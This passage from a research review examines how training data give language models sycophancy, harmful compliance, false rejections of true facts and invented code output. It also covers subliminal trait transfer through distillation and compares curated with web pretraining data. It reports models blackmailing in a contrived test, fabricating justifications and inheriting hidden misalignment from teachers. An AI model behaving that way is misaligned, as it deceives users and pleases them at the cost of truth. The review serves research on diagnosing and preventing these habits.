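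Human preferences could still have had an indirect effect. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, AI models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training. A habit that began with human ratings could therefore pass to a new model through ordinary example answers.

### Which data sets look sycophantic?

Yang and colleagues also looked for the data responsible. For each model family, they used 450 opinion questions to build a concept direction for sycophancy. They took the final model's activations on the answer that agreed with the user and subtracted its activations on the answer that disagreed. They then measured how far the model's activations pointed along this direction as it read samples of the training data.

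Fine-tuning and preference examples had the same average score for SmolLM3. Preference examples scored higher for OLMo 3, and fine-tuning examples scored higher for Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring data sets in each family were all used for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models were probably most exposed to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

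They also caution that these scores don't establish cause. They did not retrain any model without the high-scoring data. The direction may also partly measure warmth, because the top data sets tended to involve personas, named individuals and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual. Adding the direction to the activations clearly made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic in open-ended answers, but it raised OLMo 3's score only from 27.2 to 28.0 out of 100.

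Average scores are also a poor guide to what preference data teach. Each preference example pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the other. Suppose the two answers in one pair score 0.07 and 0.05 along the direction, averaging 0.06, and those in another score 0.01 and −0.01, averaging 0. The gap that training rewards is 0.02 in both pairs. Yang and colleagues found that accepted answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data seem to favour sycophancy at least a little.

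Of the three tests, only SycEval checks whether the model gives up a correct answer, and giving one up isn't always dishonest. Some of the rebuttals include reasons and citations, so they may have persuaded the model. A researcher could check this by presenting the same argument without attributing it to the user. If the model changes its answer only when the argument comes from the user, the change is probably sycophantic.

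### Tracing a habit to preference pairs

Goodfire's attribution method avoids the problem with averages because it scores the difference between the two answers in a pair. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri developed it to explain an unwanted change in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after fine-tuning, but after preference training it complied with them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

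Their method, which they call a probe, works as follows:

1. Collect 150 requests that the fine-tuned model refuses and the preference-trained model obeys.
2. Run both answers to each request through the fine-tuned model, and subtract its average activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer. The average of these differences is the behaviour vector b.
3. For each preference pair in the training data, subtract the activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted answer, which gives a vector d.
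4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity of b and d.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, repeating the preference training each time:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
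| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs did not hurt the model's scores in maths or instruction following, while swapping them slightly lowered its maths score. The probe also beat a gradient-based method and a language model that rated the answers for toxicity, although both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run on the whole data set, compared with about $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

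The method worked well on a habit that many of the pairs openly rewarded, but it didn't work on sycophantic agreement in the experiment by Blank, Ying and colleagues described earlier.

Xiao and Aranguri already knew which behaviour they were looking for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead tried to predict what a set of preference data would teach before anyone trained on it. They grouped related features from a sparse autoencoder into concepts, and compared the accepted and rejected answers. For a group of prompts k and a concept m in the answers, the score is

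Δ = average of u over prompts in k − average of u over all other prompts,

where u is how much more strongly the accepted answer expresses concept m than the rejected one does. A large positive value predicts that training will strengthen the concept on that kind of prompt.

They tested this on Dolci, an open collection that includes the preference data for OLMo 3, by training a version of Llama 3.1 8B on it. A related score, computed by searching the whole collection for each concept, explained 90% of the variation in how the model's answers changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. In one of these cases, preference training made the model more sycophantic towards users with speculative physics theories, and it more often adopted their framing instead of correcting it.

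The prompt groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, so preference training could make a model noticeably more sycophantic on one subject while barely changing its average score.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. One subtracts a penalty from the reward, the score that training tries to raise. The reward changes from r to r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. Another adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks the model to express the concept. The model can then learn the concept as a response to the instruction, and is less likely to express it when the instruction is absent.

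The researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the training prompts, and both techniques substantially reduced these traits. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable, because these traits show up throughout an answer. An answer counted as overconfident if a language model judged that it sounded overconfident. The experiment did not compare the trained model's confidence with its accuracy, so it doesn't show that the techniques improve calibration.

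### When filtering does no better than chance

As mentioned earlier, Rosser and Lee planted risky financial advice among ordinary conversations. They used 6,000 examples of each, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers, meaning broadly harmful ones, to 18.7% of unrelated questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained:

| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
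|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge had an easy task, because the bad advice was visible in the text and came from a single source. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less. This is harder to explain, but some bad examples may have mattered more than others.

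Rosser and Lee ran a harder test on ordinary data by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the data for the released model. They studied seven behaviours: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical theories, politically liberal answers, answers favourable to the Chinese government, validating the user's feelings, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal.

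Filtering the training data clearly affected only refusal. For the other behaviours, the methods rarely did better than removing examples at random. Of the seven behaviours, validating feelings is the closest to sycophancy. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", so removing 10% of the data should have been more than enough to include all of these, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold text.

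Rosser and Lee used a low-cost version of fine-tuning, and filtering might work differently in a full training run. Their model gave a usable assistant answer about half the time, compared with 98% for the released model.

### Taught a little by everything, or already there?

These failures have two main explanations. Nearly every example may teach the behaviour slightly, or earlier training may have already given the model an assistant character with these habits, and fine-tuning only brings that character out.

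Filtering would fail in either case. Suppose all 25,000 examples push a model equally towards validating feelings. Removing any 10% of them leaves 90% of the effect, so no ranking can beat random removal. Now suppose the model already has the character and needs only 1,000 examples of assistant-like text to adopt it. Removing 25% leaves 18,750 examples, so the behaviour doesn't change. Repeated facts cause this second problem for leave-one-out retraining, on a much smaller scale.

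Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that most of the behaviours come from a character the model already had before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, every behaviour except refusal still appeared to some degree. The model had already seen instruction-following and reasoning data late in pretraining, which could have established the character.

Their evidence is less clear for validating feelings. They took answers from the released model, cut them off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the model from before fine-tuning continue them. The earlier model showed most of the behaviours, but the results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the released model to refuse and to validate feelings. However, they could filter out only refusal. So at least one habit related to sycophancy seems to come from the fine-tuning data, though these methods could not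 find its source there.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* tested replacing answers as an alternative to deleting them. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data. When trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the original answers, which came from other models.

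They then changed the data only for prompts that seemed relevant. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, these were the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect, but keeping them and substituting the other models' answers removed the trait.

Luo and colleagues found that rewriting examples changed a model when deleting or reweighting them did not. When a developer deletes the clearest examples of a habit, milder ones can still teach it. Rewriting the clearest examples instead gives the model examples of a different habit.

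The date prompts were a specific source of date confusion, since swapping the answers to other groups of prompts changed it only about as much as expected from the number of swaps. Blackmail was harder to trace to a specific source. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase it.

When the two sets of answers were mixed at random, doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. Either explanation could account for this. Every example might teach the trait slightly, or the model might adopt a Gemini-like character more fully as it trains on more of Gemini's answers. Google DeepMind treats the result as mild evidence that character plays a role.

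### True facts rejected because of how the question is phrased

None of these experiments on removing or replacing data measured honesty itself, because none compared what a model told users with what it appeared to believe, as the MASK benchmark does. Goodfire measured compliance with harmful requests, and Rosser and Lee measured mostly style, political slant and refusal. Google DeepMind's date test at least concerned a factual error.

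Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied models that reject facts they seem to know. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues argue that developers build post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models also learn accidental patterns in those chunks.

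They traced one such error in Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data, which included about 11,000 prompts meant to make it less sycophantic by teaching it to challenge users. About 250 of these asked when someone invented a thing they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the training answers corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to reject the claim whenever a question took this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly said that he hadn't.

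To find patterns like this, Murray and colleagues built a tool called TURF:

1. A language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training answer.
2. Given a faulty answer, the tool picks out the feature most responsible for the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data.
3. It counts which prompt features accompany them. The most common one that also appears in the faulty prompt is the suspected trigger.

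TURF looks for a pattern across many examples rather than a single responsible document, and it doesn't use gradients. The pattern is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested the effect of the invention questions by retraining. Models rejected fewer true facts when the training data included fewer of the false-invention examples, and also when it included added questions in the same form about real inventions, with correct answers. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims in every version.

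Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the model less likely to reject true facts, so the 250 examples were only part of the cause. A developer who tested this data only on false claims would have concluded that it made the model more truthful and missed the harm to its answers about real inventions.

Another pattern in the training data led Tülu 3 to invent evidence. In one maths data set, 65% of the answers used a Python library for algebra, and 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code and made up the output, because it can't run code. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

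Presenting the output of code that never ran is close to a dishonest habit, even if every training answer was correct. A model that can't run code makes a false claim when it copies the format of an honest answer from someone who can. Murray and colleagues didn't retrain Tülu 3 without this data set, so the link between the data set and the habit is less certain than for the invention questions.

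### Habits inherited from another model

Training a model on answers written by another model is called distillation. The student can pick up habits from its teacher that no reader would notice in the answers.

In 2025, Anthropic reported an example of this, called subliminal learning. Researchers trained a student on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning, filtered to keep only correct answers and harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students with ordinary teachers did not. When the researchers asked language models to look for hidden traits in such data, the models could not find them reliably. The judge that did well on risky financial advice would therefore be much less useful here.

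Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on two open models. They instructed a teacher model to prefer owls, for example, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers on unrelated topics. The instruction affected the teacher much as adding a single vector to its activations would, and this vector also accounted for what the student learned. If the same is true of dishonest habits, a concept direction might reveal a shift too slight to see in any one answer.

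Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the Gemini results, because it depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters, so Google DeepMind concluded that something else was passing on the traits.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes other experiments in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from teacher to student, even after researchers removed the examples that obviously showed them. The paper's own method, GradDiff, is designed to identify a trait planted in a teacher's answers without being told what to look for. That would help with dishonest habits, since a developer may not know which ones a teacher has.

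Distillation can also teach a model to make up justifications for its choices. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher that had been trained to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Students from three model families learned to make up justifications too when they trained on the teacher's reasoning and answers. One student learned to rationalise breaking a rule from dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter that searched its training examples for broken rules would have found nothing to remove.

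A model trained on another model's answers doesn't always pick up all of that model's habits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American model on a Chinese model's answers to finance questions. The Chinese model was 45 points more censored on sensitive questions about China than on matched questions about other subjects, but the American model was no more censored after training than before. Their company, CTGT, sells AI to financial firms, so it has an interest in this result.

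The narrow subject may explain the difference. Finance questions rarely elicit political censorship from a teacher model, whereas the prompts in Google DeepMind's experiment covered many subjects and included the dates and role-play that turned out to matter. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a student model on a teacher's answers to a narrow set of questions and another copy on the same teacher's answers to a broad set.

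## Does curated data make models more truthful than web-scraped data?

Developers choose pretraining data by picking sources and filters, usually in the belief that cleaner text makes a better model. They seldom trace the effects of individual documents. Some kinds of curation improve scores on factual tests, especially rewriting reliable documents in new words. Choosing web pages because they resemble reliable text often works no better than choosing at random. Researchers who compare pretraining data mostly measure accuracy or loss, so there is much less evidence about calibration and honesty.

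"Curated" covers at least five practices:

- taking text from trusted sources, such as an encyclopedia;
- keeping the web pages that a classifier rates as high quality;
- using only text whose licence allows it;
- removing duplicates;
- having a language model rewrite documents.

None of these involves checking each statement against the facts, so a page can be licensed, unique and well written and still contain false statements.

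### Reliable facts diluted by other text

The best controlled evidence for trusted sources comes from small models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The facts were random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and at least 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, so at 1 bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store about six million birth dates.

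They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the models to learn about. The models still saw each useful fact 100 times, but the amount they stored about the people in the useful text fell to as little as a twentieth. In the example, the number of birth dates stored would fall from six million to 300,000.

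More training repaired most of the damage, and so did adding a special token to the start of every useful biography. The table compares each case with a baseline of 100 exposures and no junk.

| Exposures to each useful fact | Loss of capacity, no marker | Loss of capacity, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | – |

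Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learns during training which label is valuable, so nobody has to specify it. But Allen-Zhu and Li tested a single marker on invented biographies, so the result doesn't show how much real domain names would help on web text.

When the junk data described only 1,000 people over and over in different wordings, the models stored as much about the people in the useful data as before. The damage came from junk containing many facts that were each too rare to learn. On the web, such facts would be more like product serial numbers than a slogan copied a million times.

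The junk was also no less true than the useful text. The experiment therefore supports using trusted sources to teach a model more facts, but it doesn't test whether they keep it from learning falsehoods.

### Filters that look for good writing

Trusted text is scarce, so developers often search the web for pages that resemble it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method:

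1. Collect a small set of trusted text and a sample of web pages.
2. Train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Score every web page by how likely the classifier thinks it is to come from the trusted set.
4. Keep the highest-scoring pages.

An ideal classifier ranks pages by how common such pages are in the trusted set divided by how common they are on the web. Suppose encyclopedia entries make up 20% of the trusted set and 10% of the web sample, while science exercises make up 1% and 0.1%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the filter will keep the exercises first, even though the trusted set contains 20 times as many encyclopedia entries.

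Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on pages filtered in this way, using five trusted sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. But for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself, the models' loss in predicting the trusted text fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filters left the loss higher than it was with no filter.

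They conclude that these classifiers work mainly by removing bad pages, and that the "quality" the classifiers measure is close to similarity of style or subject. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a page is true. The filter could keep a myth presented like a textbook exercise and remove a correct answer in a badly spelled forum post. The experiments used general benchmarks, so they don't show how often either error happens.

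### Similarity against measured usefulness

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) compared filters of this kind with random selection. They chose training text from C4, a web collection they split into about 217 million passages, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Two of the filters, a classifier and a method called DSIR that matches patterns of words, picked text resembling a mixture of Wikipedia, books and selected web pages. A third method removed passages with similar meanings. None of the three beat random selection on average over 15 tests.

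Their own method, DsDm, uses attribution to choose passages by their estimated effect:

1. Pick target questions. They used a reading test, *Jeopardy!* questions and a test of predicting a passage's last word.
2. Use TRAK on four 125-million-parameter models to estimate a linear datamodel for the loss on each question.
3. Average each passage's weight over all the questions.
4. Keep the passages that should lower the loss most.

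These are the percentages of correct answers on three tests of knowledge. All but the last row are for 1.3-billion-parameter models.

| Selection | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Wikidata questions | School science (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7 | 40.6 | 44.8 |
| Classifier | 2.5 | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| DSIR | 3.5 | 37.7 | 39.6 |
| Deduplication | 2.4 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| DsDm | 7.1 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Random, larger model with twice the compute | 4.1 | 53.6 | 48.5 |

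DsDm nearly doubled the trivia score, though 7.1% is still low. It also had an advantage, because one of its targets, *Jeopardy!* questions, resembles trivia. The choice of target matters. When Engstrom and colleagues aimed DsDm at the word-prediction test alone, the model did worse on world knowledge than one trained on random text. But the target doesn't explain the whole gain, because the classifier and DSIR selected text resembling the same three targets and did no better than random selection.

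The classifier did as well as DsDm on the Wikidata questions, so choosing data that resembles good text can help with some facts. Deduplication also had mixed results, gaining about five points on Wikidata and losing about one on trivia.

Deduplication could change which answer a model is more likely to give. Suppose a dataset has 600 pages that repeat a myth, 500 of them copies of one article, and 400 pages that state the truth, all different. Deduplication would leave 101 pages with the myth and 400 with the truth, making the truth more common. If the copies were of a true article instead, deduplication would raise the myth's share of the pages.

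Some of the passages DsDm chose would look useless to a human editor, and an editor who kept only reliable statements would discard them. For the reading test, they included an advertisement for leather sofas and a garbled dictionary entry. Like the sentences that name only one of the two entities in a fact, such passages may help a model answer correctly without stating anything relevant.

### Rewriting trusted documents

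*Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on an open trillion-parameter model, reports a direct test of rewriting. The developers continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
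| Rewritten once | 10 | 27.39% |
| Rewritten ten times | 1 | 28.94% |

A language model rewrote the text in different styles and from different perspectives, and an automatic check compared the meaning of each new passage with the original. All three versions drew on the same documents, so more reliable sources can't explain the gain.

Repeating a single rewritten version accounted for 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, so most of the gain didn't depend on variety. The rewritten text may have been easier to learn from, or the model that rewrote it may have added facts that weren't in the original. The comparison gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model gave fewer wrong answers or just attempted more questions.

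*Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) tested variety more directly by fine-tuning a Llama model on facts about companies. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases of each fact and levelled off at about three. The rewriting model also has to be good enough, since *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that rewrites by a one-billion-parameter Llama model were of little use.

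The evidence for rewriting ordinary web pages comes from general benchmarks, and it is mixed. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) found that adding question-and-answer versions of C4 pages raised scores by about 2% on specialised knowledge and 2.5% on general understanding. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), models trained only on rewritten C4 scored 1.8 to 5.5 points lower than a model trained on the original. Neither result is strong evidence about truthfulness, because a faithful rewrite repeats any false claims in the original page, and ten rewrites give the model ten versions of them. Kimi Team lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the open problems of using rewritten text more widely, and rewrote each of its large collections at most twice.

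Removing wrong answers from fine-tuning data doesn't reliably help either. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested several ways of filtering bad answers out of a set of 63,200 generated answers to reasoning problems. In maths, keeping a random half worked better than any filter. No filter beat keeping all the answers in maths, code or science, though keeping them all gave the model twice as much data. These tests measured reasoning, not truthfulness. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured hallucinations after fine-tuning on documents written by people or by the model itself, and reports that a model's own beliefs can help improve factuality. This fits the finding by Gekhman and colleagues that true but unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate, so the most reliable text is not always the best for fine-tuning.

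### When the filtered text runs out

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens.

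With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions, however long the researchers trained on those. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered versions.

Unfiltered text takes longer to overtake filtered text when there is more text to train on. For a one-billion-parameter model and a 670-million-token sample, the unfiltered text overtook the 13% kept by the RefinedWeb filter after about one pass through the sample. With a 10-billion-token sample, this took about ten passes, a run long enough to repeat the filtered text about 77 times. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that it will take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000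 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. They expect filters to remain important when compute is limited.

Large models could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. Shuffling breaks up a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" but leaves both names on the page. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also found that unfiltered text without repetition worked better than strictly filtered text with repetition. It suggests that a moderate filter with some repetition would probably beat both.

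Mohri and colleagues measured success mainly by loss, which can fall while a model becomes more likely to repeat a myth. They expect false statements to be an exception to their results, because a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that. They argue that pages with such statements are rare. To check, they searched Common Crawl for keywords from exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify the pages. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1 in every subject.

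This is somewhat reassuring about exam facts, but few people have a reason to write false web pages about medical genetics. The ratio could be very different for questions about popular misconceptions. Even a small share of false pages can be harmful, as Alber and colleagues showed with medical misinformation.

### Coverage, compute and overlap with the test

In *Under the Influence*, a model trained on Wikipedia answered 13.4% of the factual questions correctly, while one trained on a larger sample of public-domain and openly licensed text answered 3.6%. Much of that gap came from coverage, since the licensed text covered less than a tenth of the facts well enough for the removal experiment. The two models scored almost equally well on the facts that their own training data covered. Those two sets of facts may differ in difficulty, but the licensed text seems to have lacked relevant facts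 more than it was unreliable.

A licensed collection can also be much broader than this one. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of publicly available and licensed text written by people, and chose not to use synthetic data. Measuring how that choice affected the model's truthfulness would require a second model trained the same way on different data.

Whether filtering helps can depend on the amount of compute. Filters helped in Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, which always kept enough filtered text to avoid repeating any during training, but eventually hurt when Mohri and colleagues let the filtered text run out. Although these results are compatible, a developer who read only one might choose the wrong filter.

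Overlap with the test is harder to rule out. The best trusted set for improving ARC-Easy scores was ARC-Easy itself. An encyclopedia may also contain the answers to many questions in a factual test. Training on it is a sensible way to teach those facts, but a higher score doesn't show that the model will be more truthful about other subjects.

A fairer comparison would use the same compute for each source and repeat each source's data as many times as works best. It would also count how often each source states the tested facts, and report wrong answers and refusals as well as right answers.

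### Is attribution worth the extra cost?

Developers can also choose data without attribution, by training small models on each candidate collection and choosing the one whose model performs best. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models, using 25 collections, 14 model sizes and 3 random seeds. The collections included Dolma with and without its Reddit posts, web text with filters of different strengths, and mixtures of the two. Rankings based on 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Extrapolating from several model sizes was no more efficient.

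In small models, the probability of the correct answer predicted the larger models' results at least as well as accuracy did. On five of the ten tests, it also predicted them better than measures that penalise probability on wrong answers. Contrasting true and false answers can work better for tracing an error to its source, as in the work by Ladhak and colleagues on news summaries, but it isn't necessarily better for comparing whole collections of documents.

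A small advantage in a single run may also be due to chance, because for some collections, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tests. The ten tests covered knowledge, reading and common sense, but not calibration or honesty. Magnusson and colleagues released the models, so other researchers could test their calibration without training new ones.

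Attribution can select individual passages, which small training runs can't, but it requires scoring every passage, including those the developer rejects. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that a gradient takes 24 times as much compute for a 3-billion-parameter model as for a 125-million-parameter one. DsDm uses four small models, so scoring a passage takes about a sixth as much compute as training the larger model on it. If the developer keeps one passage in ten, scoring the whole collection takes about 1.7 times as much compute as one pass of training on the selected text. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the same scoring would add only about 3% to the compute for that pass. The developer can also reuse most of the calculation for later models.

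Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should have to outperform less resource-intensive methods when both use the same total resources, including those used for attribution. They think it is most likely to do so by revealing a general property of useful text, which developers could then look for in new data using few resources.

Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting text. High scores had gone to toxic passages, but also to common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. After correcting for this, the researchers penalised only about 2% of the tokens during training, and toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The experiment doesn't show whether a simple classifier of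 toxic words would have done as well with less computation. The approach would be harder to use for false statements, because a false date looks like a true one.

### Trusted sources or breadth?

Trusted sources are most useful when compute is limited or the developer needs the model to know particular facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that a small model will waste much of its training on useless text unless something marks the useful text. Trusted sources also matter for subjects where false pages look like accurate ones. Neither a classifier that judges style nor a larger model can reliably detect such pages from the text alone, so someone has to know which publishers to trust.

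Broad data is more useful when compute is plentiful, and for the many facts that no trusted source covers. Filtering can also make facts rarer. If ten web pages give a chemist's birthday and the filter keeps one, that birthday now appears only once and counts towards the monofact rate, which sets a lower limit on how often a calibrated base model makes things up. Filtering out text with no obvious value may also remove some of the indirect evidence that models use to answer factual questions.

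A developer should be able to combine both kinds of data by keeping the broad web text, labeling every page with its source, and rewriting trusted documents that state facts the web seldom repeats. When sources disagree, the labels could also help the model learn which sites repeat a myth, instead of just giving each answer as often as it appears in the data. Users' questions don't come with source labels, though, so the developer would still have to train the model to answer as the reliable sites do.

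## Do these measurements still work at the scale of modern training?

Most experiments so far have used small models or a small part of the training data. TrackStar searched about 160 billion tokens, for example, while MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on 30 trillion. A developer with enough hardware could score a corpus of that size, but a single document's score would still be hard to trust, because the document's effect is usually smaller than the difference between two training runs. Scores for groups of documents are more stable, but when researchers tested them on a large corpus, they found clear support for the scores on a test of social reasoning and little on tests of factual knowledge.

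### What it takes to score a trillion tokens

Calculating a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work backwards from the loss. For a seven-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, that comes to about 4 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 29,000 hours, so a thousand of them would finish in just over a day.

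Real attribution runs have been much slower. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, report that scoring a billion tokens with a one-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used 20,000 GPU-hours to compute gradients for 10.5 billion tokens with OLMo 3 7B. Scaled up to a trillion tokens, these rates give:

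| Model | GPU-hours for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Seven billion parameters, ideal minimum | 29,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,900,000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 145,000 |
| Pythia 160M, with speed-ups | 7,500 |

Part of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from computing and compressing a separate gradient for every document, whereas ordinary training needs only the total for each batch. The last row shows Coalson and colleagues' result with lower numerical precision, batching and a much smaller model.

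Storing a gradient for every training document would be impossible without compression. At the average length in the OLMo 3 study, a trillion tokens make up about 540 million documents. A full gradient for a seven-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes, so storing one for every document would take 15 million terabytes. Matlin and colleagues report storing about 8 kilobytes per document, which reduces the total to 4.3 terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. They could then score the stored gradients against any number of questions on ordinary processors.

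That compression reduces billions of numbers to roughly 2,000. The simplest form of random projection to this size typically changes the similarity between two gradients by about 0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1. This error hardly matters for a document whose true similarity to the question is 0.5. But if a document's true similarity is 0.05, about 1% of unrelated documents will outscore that document by chance, or around six million documents in a trillion-token corpus.

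Subsampling leaves out whole documents. Matlin and colleagues scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in OLMo 3's pretraining data, fewer than one in 200. If ten documents give a chemist's birthday, a random sample of that size has a 96% chance of missing all ten. A sample can still show which kinds of text matter, but it is nearly useless for tracing a rare fact to the documents that state it.

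Another way to save computation is to keep the gradients that training produces anyway. Most methods make one or two extra passes over the data after training ends. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a system that compresses the gradients during training instead. It reports a quarter of the best existing tool's overhead for a model with one billion parameters, and less than half for one with 6.9 billion. The developer has to turn the system on before training starts, so it can't help an outsider study a finished model.

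### One document against the noise of training

Developers usually start training from random parameters and shuffle the documents, so the same data produce a different model each time. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that this randomness changes both the true effect of removing an example and the estimates of that effect. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK vary considerably when the data order changes. A developer who deletes documents because they scored poorly in one run may therefore see performance drop unexpectedly in the next.

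Suppose accuracy on a factual test varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, which is within the range Magnusson and colleagues measured. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a one-point effect from a set of documents takes about 16 runs with the documents and 16 without them. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a document that changes one answer in 10,000, an effect of 0.01 points, would need about 160,000 runs on each side. Retraining a large language model that many times isn't possible, so retraining can't measure such a small effect or check estimates of it from methods that need less computation.

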